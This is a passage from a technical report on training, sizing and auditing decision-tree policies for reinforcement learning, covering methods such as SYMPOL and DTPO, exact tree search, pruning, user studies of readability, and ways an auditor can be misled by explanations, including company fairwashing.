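**SYMPOL**, Marton and colleagues' method, keeps the tree hard throughout training. When the tree chooses an action, the program rounds the 62% in the example up to 100%. It ignores the rounding only when it calculates the gradient, where it uses the slope of the smooth curve. This makes the gradient slightly wrong, but it still points in a useful direction, and the tree that people read is exactly the one that training optimised. During training, a separate neural network estimates how good each state is, but the finished policy doesn't need it.

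Training hard trees is unstable because changing one test near the root can send most states to different leaves. SYMPOL reduces this instability by collecting more experience before later updates, up to 128 times as many steps as at the start. Its trees have at most 128 leaves and average about 50 nodes once redundant tests are removed.

Marton and colleagues compared these trees with distilled trees with up to eight levels and an average of 292 nodes. On Pendulum, where a motor swings up and balances a rod and all scores are negative, SYMPOL scored −323, the distilled tree −854 and a neural network −191. On other tasks the distilled trees were as good or slightly better. The large loss on Pendulum does not seem to be inherent in distillation, since Ringer and Tokic distilled a tree with up to 1,024 leaves that scored −207, close to its teacher's −174.

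**DTPO**, which Vos and Verwer (2024) present in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, applies the gradient to the tree's outputs, not to its tests. It starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability and then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current tree for 10,000 steps and estimate for each action how much better or worse it turned out than expected.
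2. Calculate, for each visited state, action probabilities that would be somewhat better than the current ones.
3. Fit a completely new tree to these improved probabilities.
4. Keep the new tree if it improves the training objective, otherwise return to the old one.

Suppose the tree gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each in some state, and "left" turned out one unit better than expected. With a learning rate of 1, the gradient for that state alone raises the target for "left" to 0.73. The new tree won't match this target exactly, because its limited number of leaves must also cover thousands of other states. Every tenth round, the program also tests a version of the tree that always takes the most probable action in each leaf, and at the end it returns the best of these versions. DTPO needs such large batches because it builds each tree from scratch, using only the latest batch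 of experience.

Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, allowing each tree up to 16 leaves. VIPER's teacher was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns Q-values. They also trained networks with PPO, the method DTPO is modelled on, which adjusts action probabilities directly. Each kind of tree tended to share the weaknesses of the related network. In a three-dimensional navigation task, the DQN never reached the goal and scored 0, so VIPER had nothing useful to imitate and also scored 0, while DTPO scored 49 and PPO 53. On a frozen lake of 12 by 12 squares, where the system has to avoid holes while slipping at random, the DQN succeeded in 64% of runs and VIPER in 62%, against 15% for DTPO and 1% for PPO. Training on rewards removes the need for a teacher, but a good policy can still be hard to discover.

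### Tests as actions

In 2021, Topin and colleagues proposed a different way to train trees on rewards. In their iterative bounding MDPs, the system can choose tests such as "is x ≤ 1?" as actions, alongside its real actions. It keeps a lower and an upper bound for every variable. A test narrows one of these bounds, while a real action changes the state and resets them all. Each test earns a reward ζ (zeta), which the designer sets to encourage or discourage testing.

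In the grid world, the bounds on x and y start at 0 and 2. From the top left cell, the system tests x ≤ 1, which narrows the bounds on x to 0 and 1, and moves right. The bounds then reset to 0 and 2. The same test now narrows the bounds on x to 1 and 2, and the system moves down into the goal. Writing down what the policy does for each set of bounds gives the one-test tree from the beginning of this report.

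This works only if the policy sees the bounds and not the state itself, since a policy with access to the state wouldn't need to run any tests. Kohler and colleagues showed in 2026 that this condition makes the task partially observable, meaning that the policy must act without seeing the whole state. The policy also has to be memoryless, depending only on the current observation, since otherwise it wouldn't correspond to a tree.

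Researchers have known since the 1990s that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy for such problems is NP-hard, even when all transition probabilities and rewards are known, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. A policy that acts at random can also beat every deterministic one. In the grid world without any tests, all four cells look the same, and tossing a coin between "right" and "down" eventually leads to the goal from every cell, while any fixed action fails from at least two. Standard learning algorithms also have difficulty because the value of an observation depends on which underlying states produce it, and that changes whenever the policy changes.

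Kohler and colleagues then tested the method on this grid world, for which they could calculate the best tree by hand. They trained 100 times with each of 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1, a range in which the one-test tree is almost always the best deterministic solution. Training most often produced a tree with no tests, which repeats a single action forever. At ζ = 0.5, their formulas give this tree a value of about 50, well below the one-test tree's value of about 74.

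Their formulas also show that when tests are treated as actions, each test takes up a time step in which the system could have collected reward. With no reward for running tests (ζ = 0), the one-test tree is worth 48.8 in the enlarged process, less than the 49.75 of "always move right", although it is worth 99.0 in the actual grid world. A designer therefore has to reward the system for running tests, but from ζ = 1 upwards, the best policy is to run tests forever.

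In a second experiment, Kohler and colleagues varied the settings of the learning algorithms widely. Q-learning, a basic algorithm that keeps a table of Q-values, found the one-test tree in only 3% of its training runs. It solved the task in 50% of runs when it could see the full state. The 50% figure is low for a world with four cells because it averages over many unsuitable settings, but the settings alone can't explain the gap. Kohler and colleagues also tried a task in which the next state doesn't depend on the action, so partial observability causes no difficulty. The algorithms consistently found the best tree for that task.

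The supplement repeats a cart-pole experiment from Topin and colleagues' 2021 paper, with trees of at most two levels and a maximum score of 200. The best version of the method averaged 139. The trees it produced most often were trivial and scored about 10, while a typical tree learned by imitation scored 185. Topin and colleagues had found the two approaches about equally good, but they did not describe how they limited tree depth, so the repetition may differ from the original.

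Kohler and colleagues conclude that trying to overcome the partial observability "seems like a bad research direction" and recommend imitation or trees with a fixed structure, a group that includes SYMPOL. They also point out that the method can learn from trial runs, like any other reinforcement learning method. Vos and Verwer had set it aside because they thought it needed a full description of the MDP.

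### Searching all small trees

If the trees are small enough, a computer can search systematically for the best one. This is trivial for the grid world, where trees with at most one test express only 28 policies. But the number grows quickly. Suppose a designer allows 10 thresholds for each of the four cart-pole variables, which gives 40 possible tests. A full tree with two levels has three tests and four leaves, so there are about a million ways to fill it in (40³ · 2⁴). With three levels, there are about 42 trillion (40⁷ · 2⁸).

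Search methods therefore try to discard large groups of trees without evaluating each one. A common technique, branch and bound, divides the trees into groups, calculates an upper limit on the return in each group, and discards every group whose limit is below the best return found so far. In the grid world, any tree that moves left whenever x ≤ 1 never reaches the goal from the two cells on the left. Even with perfect behaviour on the right, its average return can't exceed (100 + 99)/4 = 49.75. Once the program has found the tree with a return of 99.0, it can discard this whole group, however many tests the trees in it apply on the right.

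In *SPOT*, Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) write the search for the best tree as a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem with linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as 1 if a node uses a certain test and 0 if it doesn't. They solve it with a form of branch and bound that separates the conditions on the tree from those on the MDP, so that many computers can work in parallel. They report that their method is about ten times as fast as earlier ones and handles MDPs with many more states.

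*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) introduced dtPaynt, a tool that also starts from a known MDP. It treats all trees of a given size as one family of policies and calculates limits on how well these policies can perform. If the limits are inconclusive, it splits the family and repeats the calculation. An SMT solver, the kind of program that found the counterexample in toy Pong, checks whether a tree of that size can express a particular policy.

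Both methods need a list of states and the transition probabilities between them, which rules out most physical systems. *In Search of Trees* (2025) requires only a simulator whose outcomes don't depend on chance. Its algorithm simulates possible trees and uses the record of each run to skip others. If no state in a cart-pole run had an angle between 0.02 and 0.03, moving the tree's angle threshold from 0.02 to 0.03 would produce the same run, so the algorithm can skip that tree. The resulting tree is optimal for the chosen start states and thresholds, but not necessarily for others.

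A complete search finds the best tree of a given size, so no return is lost by missing a better one. If the best tree with four leaves still has a lower return than the best policy overall, the difference is due to the four-leaf limit. Neither imitation nor training on rewards can establish that the limit is responsible.

### Pruning a finished tree

Distilled trees often contain unnecessary tests, so pruning them after training can help. Ringer and Tokic (2026, still under revision) run their trees and count how often each node is used. Their program removes a batch of the least used nodes, merges neighbouring leaves that now give the same action, and measures the reward again. If the reward has dropped too far, it restores the nodes and tries half the batch. It stops when no further removal is acceptable. On most tasks, this worked better than cutting the tree at a fixed depth or removing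 tests whose branches contained nearly uniform actions.

For a version of LunarLander with continuous thrust, they list the intermediate trees. The teacher scored 262, and a score of 200 counts as solving the task:

| Leaves | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236 |
| 654 | 219 |
| 120 | 155 |
| 32 | 206 |
| 29 | 185 |

The tree with 32 leaves scores higher than the one with 120, so an engineer who stopped shrinking the tree at the first clear drop in score would have kept one that was almost four times as large and performed worse. But scores vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations of around 90 to 165, so differences of 20 points mean little. On most tasks, Ringer and Tokic found a size below which the reward collapsed.

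Removing rarely used nodes poses a particular safety risk, because a branch that the policy needs once in 10,000 runs, for example to recover from a gust of wind, will be among the first candidates for removal. Ringer and Tokic know that some rarely used nodes are crucial for the reward, so they measure the reward after every cut. This protects only against problems that occur during the measurement. Anyone who verifies a policy should therefore verify the pruned tree, not the original.

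### How much performance is lost?

The broadest comparison is the 2025 evaluation by Kohler and colleagues, who distilled existing neural networks into about 40,000 policies. These were linear policies, ordinary and oblique trees with up to 128 nodes, and small neural networks. About 35,000 were for simple control tasks such as cart-pole, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games with lists of objects as input.

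The distilled policies almost always matched their teachers on the simple control tasks, but the average policy fell short of its teacher on the robot tasks and the Atari games. Among the imitation methods, behaviour cloning was clearly worse than DAgger, and the weighted version of DAgger that VIPER uses did best on the Atari games.

No policy class was best on every task. Small neural networks tended to get the highest rewards on simple control tasks, while trees tended to do so on the Atari games. A small network best combined reward and readability on LunarLander, and a tree did on Pong. Only fairly simple policies solved Pong. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity helped the policy generalise, much as a straight line through noisy data can predict better than a curve through every point.

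Every class failed on Seaquest, but this is limited evidence against trees because the trees had at most 128 nodes and Kohler and colleagues repeated each Atari experiment only five times. A larger tree, or one trained on more data, might have succeeded.

Some results for single tasks show how much depends on the size of the tree and the quality of the network:

| Task | Tree | Score of tree | Score of network | Source |
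|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | at most 16 leaves | 494 | 493 | Vos and Verwer |
| Cart-pole with swing-up | at most 16 leaves | 444 | 599 | Vos and Verwer |
| LunarLander | at most 128 leaves | −57 | 241 | Marton and colleagues |
| LunarLander | at most 1,024 leaves | 233 | 149 | Ringer and Tokic |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Half-cheetah | at most 1,024 leaves | 5,023 | 8,898 | Ringer and Tokic |
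| Walker2d | at most 1,024 leaves | 1,815 | 3,917 | Ringer and Tokic |

The percentage of its teacher's score that a tree loses depends as much on the teacher network as on the tree. In the first LunarLander row, the tree performs very badly. In the second, a larger tree scores 233, which beats its own poor teacher but is slightly below the 241 of the first row's network. In the half-cheetah rows, the first tree keeps 96% of its teacher's score and the second keeps only 56%, yet the second tree is smaller and scores higher because its teacher was much better.

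Vos and Verwer report that a tree beat both neural networks on 4 of their 17 tasks, but the lead was never larger than the standard error, so it is safer to say that the trees matched the networks on those tasks. The trees lost most clearly on cart-pole with swing-up, where the pole starts out hanging down, and on tic-tac-toe, where the better tree scored 0.86 and the better network 0.98.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, has long argued that readable models need not be less accurate than opaque ones, especially when the input variables are meaningful. In 2022, she, Mansour and Moshkovitz extended the argument to reinforcement learning in *There Is No Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*. They prove that every maze with continuous positions has a small oblique decision tree that acts optimally, and they show how to construct it.

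For mazes, this settles the question of return, but Kohler and colleagues object in their 2025 evaluation that it doesn't settle readability, since a tree policy is not necessarily readable. Other results support Rudin beyond mazes. Vos and Verwer found nearly optimal trees for cart-pole with only four leaves, and in 2018 Mania and colleagues solved simulated-robot tasks with linear policies. Marton and colleagues found that trees had an advantage in grid worlds with discrete objects. In one that requires finding a gap in a wall of lava, SYMPOL scored 0.95 and a neural network scored 0.76.

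The results for Walker2d and half-cheetah go against Rudin's view but don't refute it. They show that certain algorithms failed to find a good tree of a certain size, not that no such tree exists. Nor do they show that a tree can be readable without losing accuracy. A tree with enough leaves can approximate almost any policy, as the staircase does with the diagonal, so a designer can nearly always recover lost return by using a larger tree. The pole that starts upright needs 4 leaves, and the one that has to swing up first needs at least 64. To assess a trade-off, we therefore need to know how much return is possible with a tree small enough for people to read. Exact search can calculate this for tasks with a manageable list of states, but no one has yet done so for a running robot with 17 continuous variables.

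## Can people work out what a readable policy will do?

How small a tree has to be depends on what its reader wants to know. An operator who wants to know what a machine will do next needs only the action for its current state. An auditor needs to know what the policy does in every state that a constraint covers, which may mean reading half the tree.

### One decision and the whole rule

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton distinguishes three levels of model transparency. Simulatability applies to the whole model, decomposability to its individual parts, and algorithmic transparency to the training method. Simulatability can mean following one decision or understanding the whole rule, the two senses mentioned earlier.

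The table applies both senses to four possible cart-pole policies. The trees are balanced, and the linear policy computes one score per action. The network has one hidden layer of two units, each of which computes a weighted sum and replaces negative values with zero.

| Policy | Work for one action | Length of the whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with 16 leaves | 4 comparisons | 15 tests and 16 actions |
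| Tree with 1,024 leaves | 10 comparisons | 1,023 tests and 1,024 actions |
| Linear policy | 8 multiplications, 8 additions, 1 comparison | 10 numbers |
| Small network | 12 multiplications, 12 additions, 3 comparisons | 16 numbers |

Finding a single action takes far less work with the large tree than with the network, but the tree is far longer, which is why Lipton thinks a compact network can be easier to take in than a very deep tree. The network's 16 numbers still take longer to understand than to read, because each hidden unit is either active or zero. The network therefore amounts to as many as four linear rules, and the reader has to work out where each applies.

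A policy's class doesn't guarantee that it is simulatable. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a very large number of simple rules would stop a person from working out the decision in their head, and *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) rejects the idea that trees are always simulatable and neural networks never are. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of prediction models, limits the depth of its trees to ensure simulatability, but a limit of ten levels would still allow the large tree in the table. A limit on the number of leaves can still allow long decision paths. A rule list with 31 conditions has 32 outcomes, the same as a balanced tree with five levels, but some states take 31 comparisons in the list and only five in the tree.

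Suppose an auditor wants to check that a cart-pole tree never pushes left when the pole leans more than 5° to the right. The auditor can check a single state by following it through the tree. To check all states, the auditor has to find every leaf with the action "push left" and confirm that the tests above it rule out such a lean. If half the leaves of the large tree have that action, the auditor has to check 512 leaves.

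A survey in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability by asking people for the output of a formula, and decomposability by asking how the formula behaves when one variable changes within an interval. The second kind of question is closer to an audit and can be much harder. For example, with the car at position 0.4 in the three-line MountainCar policy from earlier, it is easy to calculate that the engine pushes left at a speed of 0.02 and coasts at 0.04. But someone who checked only 0.02 and 0.04 would miss that the policy pushes right at speeds between about 0.031 and 0.032.

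### Tracing a policy by hand

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) gave 15 people three cart-pole policies in an online questionnaire: a decision tree, a decision list (another name for a rule list) and a neural network. For each policy, participants worked out the action in five states, then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a seven-point scale. The researchers also recorded how long participants took.

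The participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them. The difference in time was very consistent across participants. Friedman's test, which ranks the three policies by speed for each person, gave a value of 26, where the maximum of 30 would mean that all 15 people had the same order.

The network in this comparison was much simpler than a real one. To spare the participants frustration, Silva and colleagues reduced its weights to two possible values and removed the steps that make a network non-linear. When the participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. The real gap in effort is therefore probably larger than the measured one.

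However, Silva and colleagues report only ratings and times, not how many of the predicted actions were correct. Someone can trace a rule quickly and get it wrong, or feel that they understand it when they don't. The study is good evidence that people find small trees and lists easier to use than even a simplified network, but weaker evidence that they predict the policy's actions more accurately with them.

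To measure how accurately people can predict a policy's actions, Qian and colleagues showed 50 participants a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and asked what it would do in four states. They recorded the answers and response times, and had participants rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. They conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust, but they tested only one tree and no other form of policy, so the study can't show whether a tree works better than the alternatives. Comparing predictions made before and after participants saw the tree would at least have shown what it added. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), for example, participants predicted a car's actions first from video alone and then with an added explanation.

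It is also unclear which tree the 50 participants read. The published tree first tests feature F13, but the four questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, so nobody could get past that test. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025) describes an earlier version of the method with a tree that tests all three features. In the second question, feature 12 is about 6,893 (below that tree's threshold of 14,173), feature 4 is 765 (below 2,305) and feature 2 is 6,188 (below 6,695), which leads to action 7.

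The participants therefore presumably saw the older tree. Qian and Zhao fitted it to 36 selected states, whereas the newer method uses all the states from 1,000 runs. If they saw the older tree, the study's results don't necessarily apply to the newer one.

The drawing of the newer tree also shows only the top three levels of a larger tree, so a reader can follow it correctly and still mispredict what the full tree will do. In one leaf of the drawing, the original network had chosen action 7 in 75,899 of the 76,141 recorded states, or 99.7%. In the other 242 states, the omitted levels may lead to a different action.

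People sometimes read a distilled tree to predict what the network it imitates will do. Their predictions can be wrong because they misread the tree or because the tree differs from the network. For one LunarLander network, Qian and colleagues found that the tree chose the same action in 78% of states, so even someone who never misread the tree would be wrong about the network in the other 22%. This second source of error disappears if the tree itself controls the lander.

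Neither experiment required participants to understand a whole policy. Four questions lead to at most four leaves and five questions to at most five, so participants could ignore the rest of the policy.

### Predicting what happens later

In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 participants watched trained systems play the strategy game StarCraft II and wrote 240 explanations of the systems' behaviour. The explanations mostly referred to a future action that depended on the current one. For example, one participant thought the system would train marines right away so that it would have an army to attack with. A path through a decision tree gives only the conditions that led to the current action, such as "fewer than ten marines", and leaves out the future action.

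The researchers therefore combined a decision tree with a causal model of the game and a neural network that predicts the later action. They tested these explanations on 90 people in three scenarios: a battle, a search-and-rescue mission and a joint building task. They measured how well participants predicted the system's actions and how satisfied they were with the explanations, and reported better results than with two other kinds of explanation. Because the explanations also relied on the causal model and the neural network, the experiment doesn't show how much people would have gained from reading the tree alone. The researchers also criticise earlier work for calling tree policies interpretable without testing them on people.

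*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a test with questions about whole runs. Participants saw summaries of how a team of robots divides up its tasks, in a new format and in a more familiar flowchart style. They then answered questions about whether certain robots can complete a task, which robots are most likely to, and in what order the tasks must happen. A question about what must happen resembles a constraint, because the answer has to hold in every run.

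Participants answered more questions correctly with the new format, but their ratings showed only a limited preference for it. The researchers suspect people liked the flowchart because they were used to it, even though it made coordination between the robots harder to see. Participants read a summary of the policy, so the result doesn't show whether they could have answered the same questions from the rules themselves.

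### Trust and finding faults

This gap between ratings and correct answers is a reason to be careful with trust scores. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* raises the same concern about a 2016 experiment on teams of people and robots. The participants reported more trust after receiving explanations, but it was unclear whether they understood the robot better. A high average trust score is of little use in an audit. Researchers have to show people both a sound policy and a faulty one to test whether they trust the sound one more, as they should.

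Predicting actions also doesn't test whether people can find faults in a policy. Suppose someone reverses a sign in the one-line cart-pole policy, so that it pushes the cart away from a falling pole. A participant who does the arithmetic right will predict every action and get full marks, even if they don't notice that the pole will fall. To find the fault, they also need an idea of what the policy should do.

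The experiment in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) comes closer to this. Participants gave feedback to a system in a grid world with coloured balls and lava, then assessed updated versions of its policy. However, they judged the policies from demonstrations and did not read any rules. A better score in this grid world also doesn't mean that a policy is free of faults. A blue ball adds 4 points, a lava tile subtracts 3 and each step subtracts 0.1, so an update that crosses one lava tile to reach an extra blue ball raises the score if the detour takes fewer than ten additional steps. Someone who wants the system never to touch lava would still have to reject the update.

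A well-known experiment on noticing mistakes comes from supervised learning, where a model makes predictions but does not control anything. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple formula, and showed only some of them its weights. When the formula had few variables, those who saw the weights were better at working out what it would predict. But people who saw the weights were worse at noticing and correcting the formula's large mistakes, apparently because the extra information overloaded them.

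If the same is true of policies, making a rule visible could help people predict what it will do and still make them worse at catching its errors. That is far from certain, because the participants were estimating prices, not looking for faults. An auditor who checks each leaf of a tree against a written constraint has a more focused task. The experiment does show that researchers have to test both abilities, because they can't infer one from the other.

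### Measures that need no participants

Experiments with people are expensive, and their results depend on who takes part and the task they are given. Most researchers therefore use a proxy, a quantity that a computer can measure in place of human understanding. Bastani and colleagues, for instance, count a tree's nodes, and Ringer and Tokic count its leaves. Such counts help compare two trees, but they don't reflect how few nodes a single decision passes through, and they can't be used to compare a tree with a network, which has no leaves.

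Kohler and colleagues use one proxy for each sense of simulatability. They measure computing time per action as a proxy for following a decision, and the size of the written policy in bytes as a proxy for reading all of it.

Both numbers depend heavily on how the policy is programmed. When Kohler and colleagues measured policies as ordinary saved files, policies of the same class scored almost the same however many parameters they had. This contradicts user research, which found that a tree's size affects how easy it is to understand. Kohler's team therefore unfolds every policy into plain Python, as they did with the MountainCar policy, using the same formatting rules. They then run each policy 100 times on the same type of processor.

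After unfolding, the number of parameters makes a clear difference. Trees then do better on time, while small networks can do better on size, because a tree includes all of its tests but skips most of them in any one decision, as the table at the start of this section shows.

Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that it remains open how well these numerical proxies, including those in their own work, match what people can understand. They write that controlled user studies are necessary.

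Kohler and colleagues reply that their proxies lead to the same conclusions as existing research. The ranking by time agrees with the user studies mentioned earlier, which favoured trees over equations, and the ranking by size agrees with Lipton's argument about deep trees and compact networks. They also found that the networks rated as more readable took less time to verify formally.

This reply supports the proxies less than it seems to. The two proxies can rank trees and networks in opposite orders, so one of them was likely to agree with the user studies. The other is supported by an argument rather than an experiment. The user studies also involved classification, such as predicting protein function, and Kohler and colleagues tested no new participants. Verification time measures how hard a policy is for a solver, and people may find different things hard.

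Computing time and size in bytes are also likely to be imperfect measures of how easily a person can follow a policy. A processor multiplies two numbers about as easily as it compares them, while a person working by hand takes much longer to multiply 30.830 by 0.02 than to see which is larger. Computing time may therefore understate the advantage of trees, which rely on comparisons. Size in bytes can even increase as a policy becomes easier to read, as when `angular_velocity` replaces `s[3]` in a cart-pole policy. Neither proxy measures whether the variables mean anything, so a short tree over the unnamed features of Ms. Pac-Man can get an excellent score.

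Someone who supervises a machine may also have to follow many decisions in a row. Following the 16-leaf tree through a 500-step cart-pole run takes 2,000 comparisons. Kohler and colleagues therefore also added up the computing time over whole runs, and found the same trade-offs between readability and reward as when they timed single actions.

The timings from Silva and colleagues give some direct support for using computing time as a proxy, because people also took longer with the network than with the tree or the list. A comparable test of size in bytes would need questions that can't be answered by following a single path, such as whether a policy ever takes a certain action within a given range of states. Researchers could then check whether people make more mistakes as the written policy gets longer.

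## What can an auditor miss when every rule is visible?

Suppose an auditor has all the rules of a policy, knows what every variable means and makes none of the reading errors described above. The auditor then knows which action the policy gives in every state, but may still not know why it gives that action, what the action leads to, or whether this is the policy that runs the machine.

### The path is not the reason

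A machine should stop if either of two alarms is on. A decision tree for this could be:

```
if alarm 1 is on:       stop
else if alarm 2 is on:  stop
else:                   run
```

When only alarm 2 is on, the path through the tree has two conditions, "alarm 1 is off" and "alarm 2 is on". The first is irrelevant to stopping, because the machine would also stop if alarm 1 were on, but an auditor could easily read both as the reason. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call such a path redundant. Unlike the superfluous tests that Ringer and Tokic prune, the test on alarm 1 must stay in this tree, because without it the machine would keep running when only alarm 1 is on.

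Some redundancy is unavoidable. Suppose a tree must decide to stop if any of ten alarms is on. Whichever alarm it tests first, the decision is made if that alarm is on, and otherwise the same problem remains with nine alarms. Every correct tree therefore has a path on which nine alarms are off and the tenth is on, although the tenth alone is reason enough to stop. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza et al., 2020) examines published trees from algorithms that search for the best small tree, and reports that between 55% and 75% of the paths contained unnecessary tests. On one path with five tests, two were enough. Even a textbook tree that separates crosses from circles with only two tests has a path with an unnecessary test.

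Redundant conditions in a path only slow down an auditor who is looking for forbidden actions, since the path still correctly describes which states lead to the leaf. They do harm when someone uses the path as an explanation. A physician, for example, may look at the wrong symptoms because the path to a diagnosis contains conditions that made no difference.

A short program can remove the redundant conditions from the path. It drops each condition in turn and puts it back if a leaf with a different action fits the remaining conditions. In the example, it first drops "alarm 1 is off". The only leaf with a different action is "run", which requires alarm 2 to be off, so it doesn't fit and the condition stays out. The program then drops "alarm 2 is on". Now "run" fits, so the program puts this condition back, and it becomes the whole explanation.

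Izza and colleagues prove that finding a reason from which no feature can be removed takes only polynomial time, which in practice means a negligible wait. Such a reason is not necessarily the shortest or the only one. For one state in a published tree, features 2 and 4 together guarantee the output, and so do features 3 and 5, so either pair correctly explains it.

### Sensible rules and bad runs

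Suppose water takes five seconds to travel from a mixer tap to the shower head. Every second, a policy measures the water temperature at the shower head. It turns the tap 1 °C warmer if the water is below 38 °C, turns it 1 °C cooler if the water is above 38 °C, and leaves the tap alone if the water is at exactly 38 °C. Few people would object to any of these rules.

If the water starts at 33 °C, the tap reaches 38 °C after five seconds. The water at the shower head is still at 33 °C, so the policy keeps turning the tap up. By the time the first water at 38 °C arrives, the tap is at 43 °C. The policy then turns it back and overshoots in the other direction, and the temperature swings between 33 and 43 °C forever. The toy Pong paddle that swung back and forth near the edge was a similar case.

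A reader could not point to a mistake in the rules. The fault comes from how the rules interact with the length of the pipe, and each action affects measurements that the policy will only see later. The same can happen over years if a bank lends only to people who have repaid a loan before. The people it rejects never get the chance to qualify, so the rule rejects them again the next time.

A readable policy makes this problem easier to investigate but doesn't solve it. Anyone who knows the three rules and the five-second delay can calculate the swing on paper. For a more complex system, the auditor needs a model of how the world responds and a method for tracing the policy's behavior in that model.

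### When the tree only describes a network

If a distilled tree only serves to explain a network that still controls the system, a high rate of agreement between the two can hide disagreement in the states that matter most. Suppose a delivery robot meets an obstacle in one state out of a thousand. The tree brakes for obstacles and the network doesn't, but they agree everywhere else, so their rate of agreement is 99.9%. An auditor who reads the tree will approve a robot that drives into obstacles.

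A tree can match the network in every sampled state and still disagree with it in others. If the two agree in 10,000 independently sampled states, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 0.03%, at 95% confidence. For a controller that makes 50 decisions a second, or 180,000 an hour, that rate would mean 54 disagreements an hour.

Even complete agreement on one task may not carry over to a slightly longer one. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks to imitate the same expert, a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. To compare the networks, they used a model checker, a program that works out which states a policy can reach and with what probability. They found that 82 of the networks always completed the five jobs and behaved identically on that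 task. When they gave five of these 82 networks seven jobs, the probabilities of success were 1, 0.94, 0.18, 0 and 0.

The result applies to trees that explain networks, although none of these policies was a tree. A tree could match a network throughout the five-job task, and an auditor would still not know whether the network will strand the taxi on the seventh job.

The simplest remedy, as with the lunar lander above, is to put the tree itself in control. The tree may still fail at seven jobs, but the auditor can at least look for the failure in the policy that is making the decisions.

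### Explanations that someone chose because they look fair

A company can also deliberately exploit the gap between an explanation and a model. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use the title term to mean creating the false impression that a model respects ethical values. To show that the risk is real, they searched for rule lists that imitate an unfair model but appear fairer. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive a positive prediction.

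| Data | Difference in the model | Difference in the rule list | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census, predicting high income (by sex) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Florida offenders, predicting reoffending (by race) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The second rule list should not convince anyone, since it contradicts the model in a quarter of cases. The first is more worrying, and an even closer match is possible. If a model approves 43 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a rule list that rejects seven more of the men but otherwise matches the model reduces the difference in approval rates from 13 percentage points to 6. It still agrees with the model on 193 of the 200 people, or 96.5%.

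Explanations for single decisions are even easier to manipulate, because they have to match the model for only one person. The census data included 2,634 women whom the model rejected while treating people similar to them unequally by sex. For each woman, Aïvodji and colleagues found a rule list that also rejected her but showed no difference between the sexes among people similar to her.

The rule lists agreed with the model slightly less often for people outside the group whose treatment they were meant to explain. An auditor could therefore test an explanation on people outside that group. However, a small drop in agreement proves little, because almost any fitted rule does a bit worse on new data.

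This trick stops working if the rule list itself makes the decisions, since a list that treats people more equally on paper then does so in practice. The company could still show the auditor one rule list and use another. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) analyses a company whose deployed model agrees with the audited one only on the cases the auditor inspected. Larger audits and stricter fairness limits reduced the scope for this manipulation but did not eliminate it.

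*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes a countermeasure in which the company must give its model's answers for a large set of cases without learning which of them the auditor will use. Suppose hiding the unfairness takes false answers in 7% of cases. A company that knows the auditor's 100 cases needs 7 false answers, but one that must answer 10,000 cases without knowing which 100 the auditor will use needs about 700. Each false answer gives someone another chance to notice that a real decision differed from the answer the company gave.

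### Permitted features that stand in for forbidden ones

In the census experiment, sex was the second most important input for the original model and the least important for the rule list. But a difference of 0.058 between men and women remained, presumably because other inputs carried information about sex.

Such a proxy can be hard to spot even in a short rule, because several weak proxies can combine into a strong one. Suppose a bank may not consider sex, and equal numbers of men and women apply. Its decision tree tests for part-time work, a career break and a certain occupation. Each of these applies to 70% of the women and 30% of the men, independently of the other two. A leaf that requires one of them contains 70% women. A leaf that requires all three contains 34.3% of the female applicants (0.7³) and 2.7% of the male applicants (0.3³), so it is about 93% women. An auditor who assessed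 the tests one by one would find each unremarkable and could miss how strongly they indicate sex in combination.

This problem remains when the tree makes the decisions. Reading the tree more carefully doesn't help, because the 70% and 30% are facts about the applicants. The auditor needs data on real applicants that includes their sex, which the bank may not have collected. With that data, the tree has a clear advantage over a network, because the auditor can count the men and women in each leaf and see which tests separate them.

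The count doesn't show whether the rule is acceptable. Part-time work may affect whether someone can repay a loan, and lawmakers or the bank have to decide how large a difference that justifies.

### One rule out of many

Often, many different trees predict about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same events. A training program usually returns only one of these trees, which can make it seem like the only one the data support.

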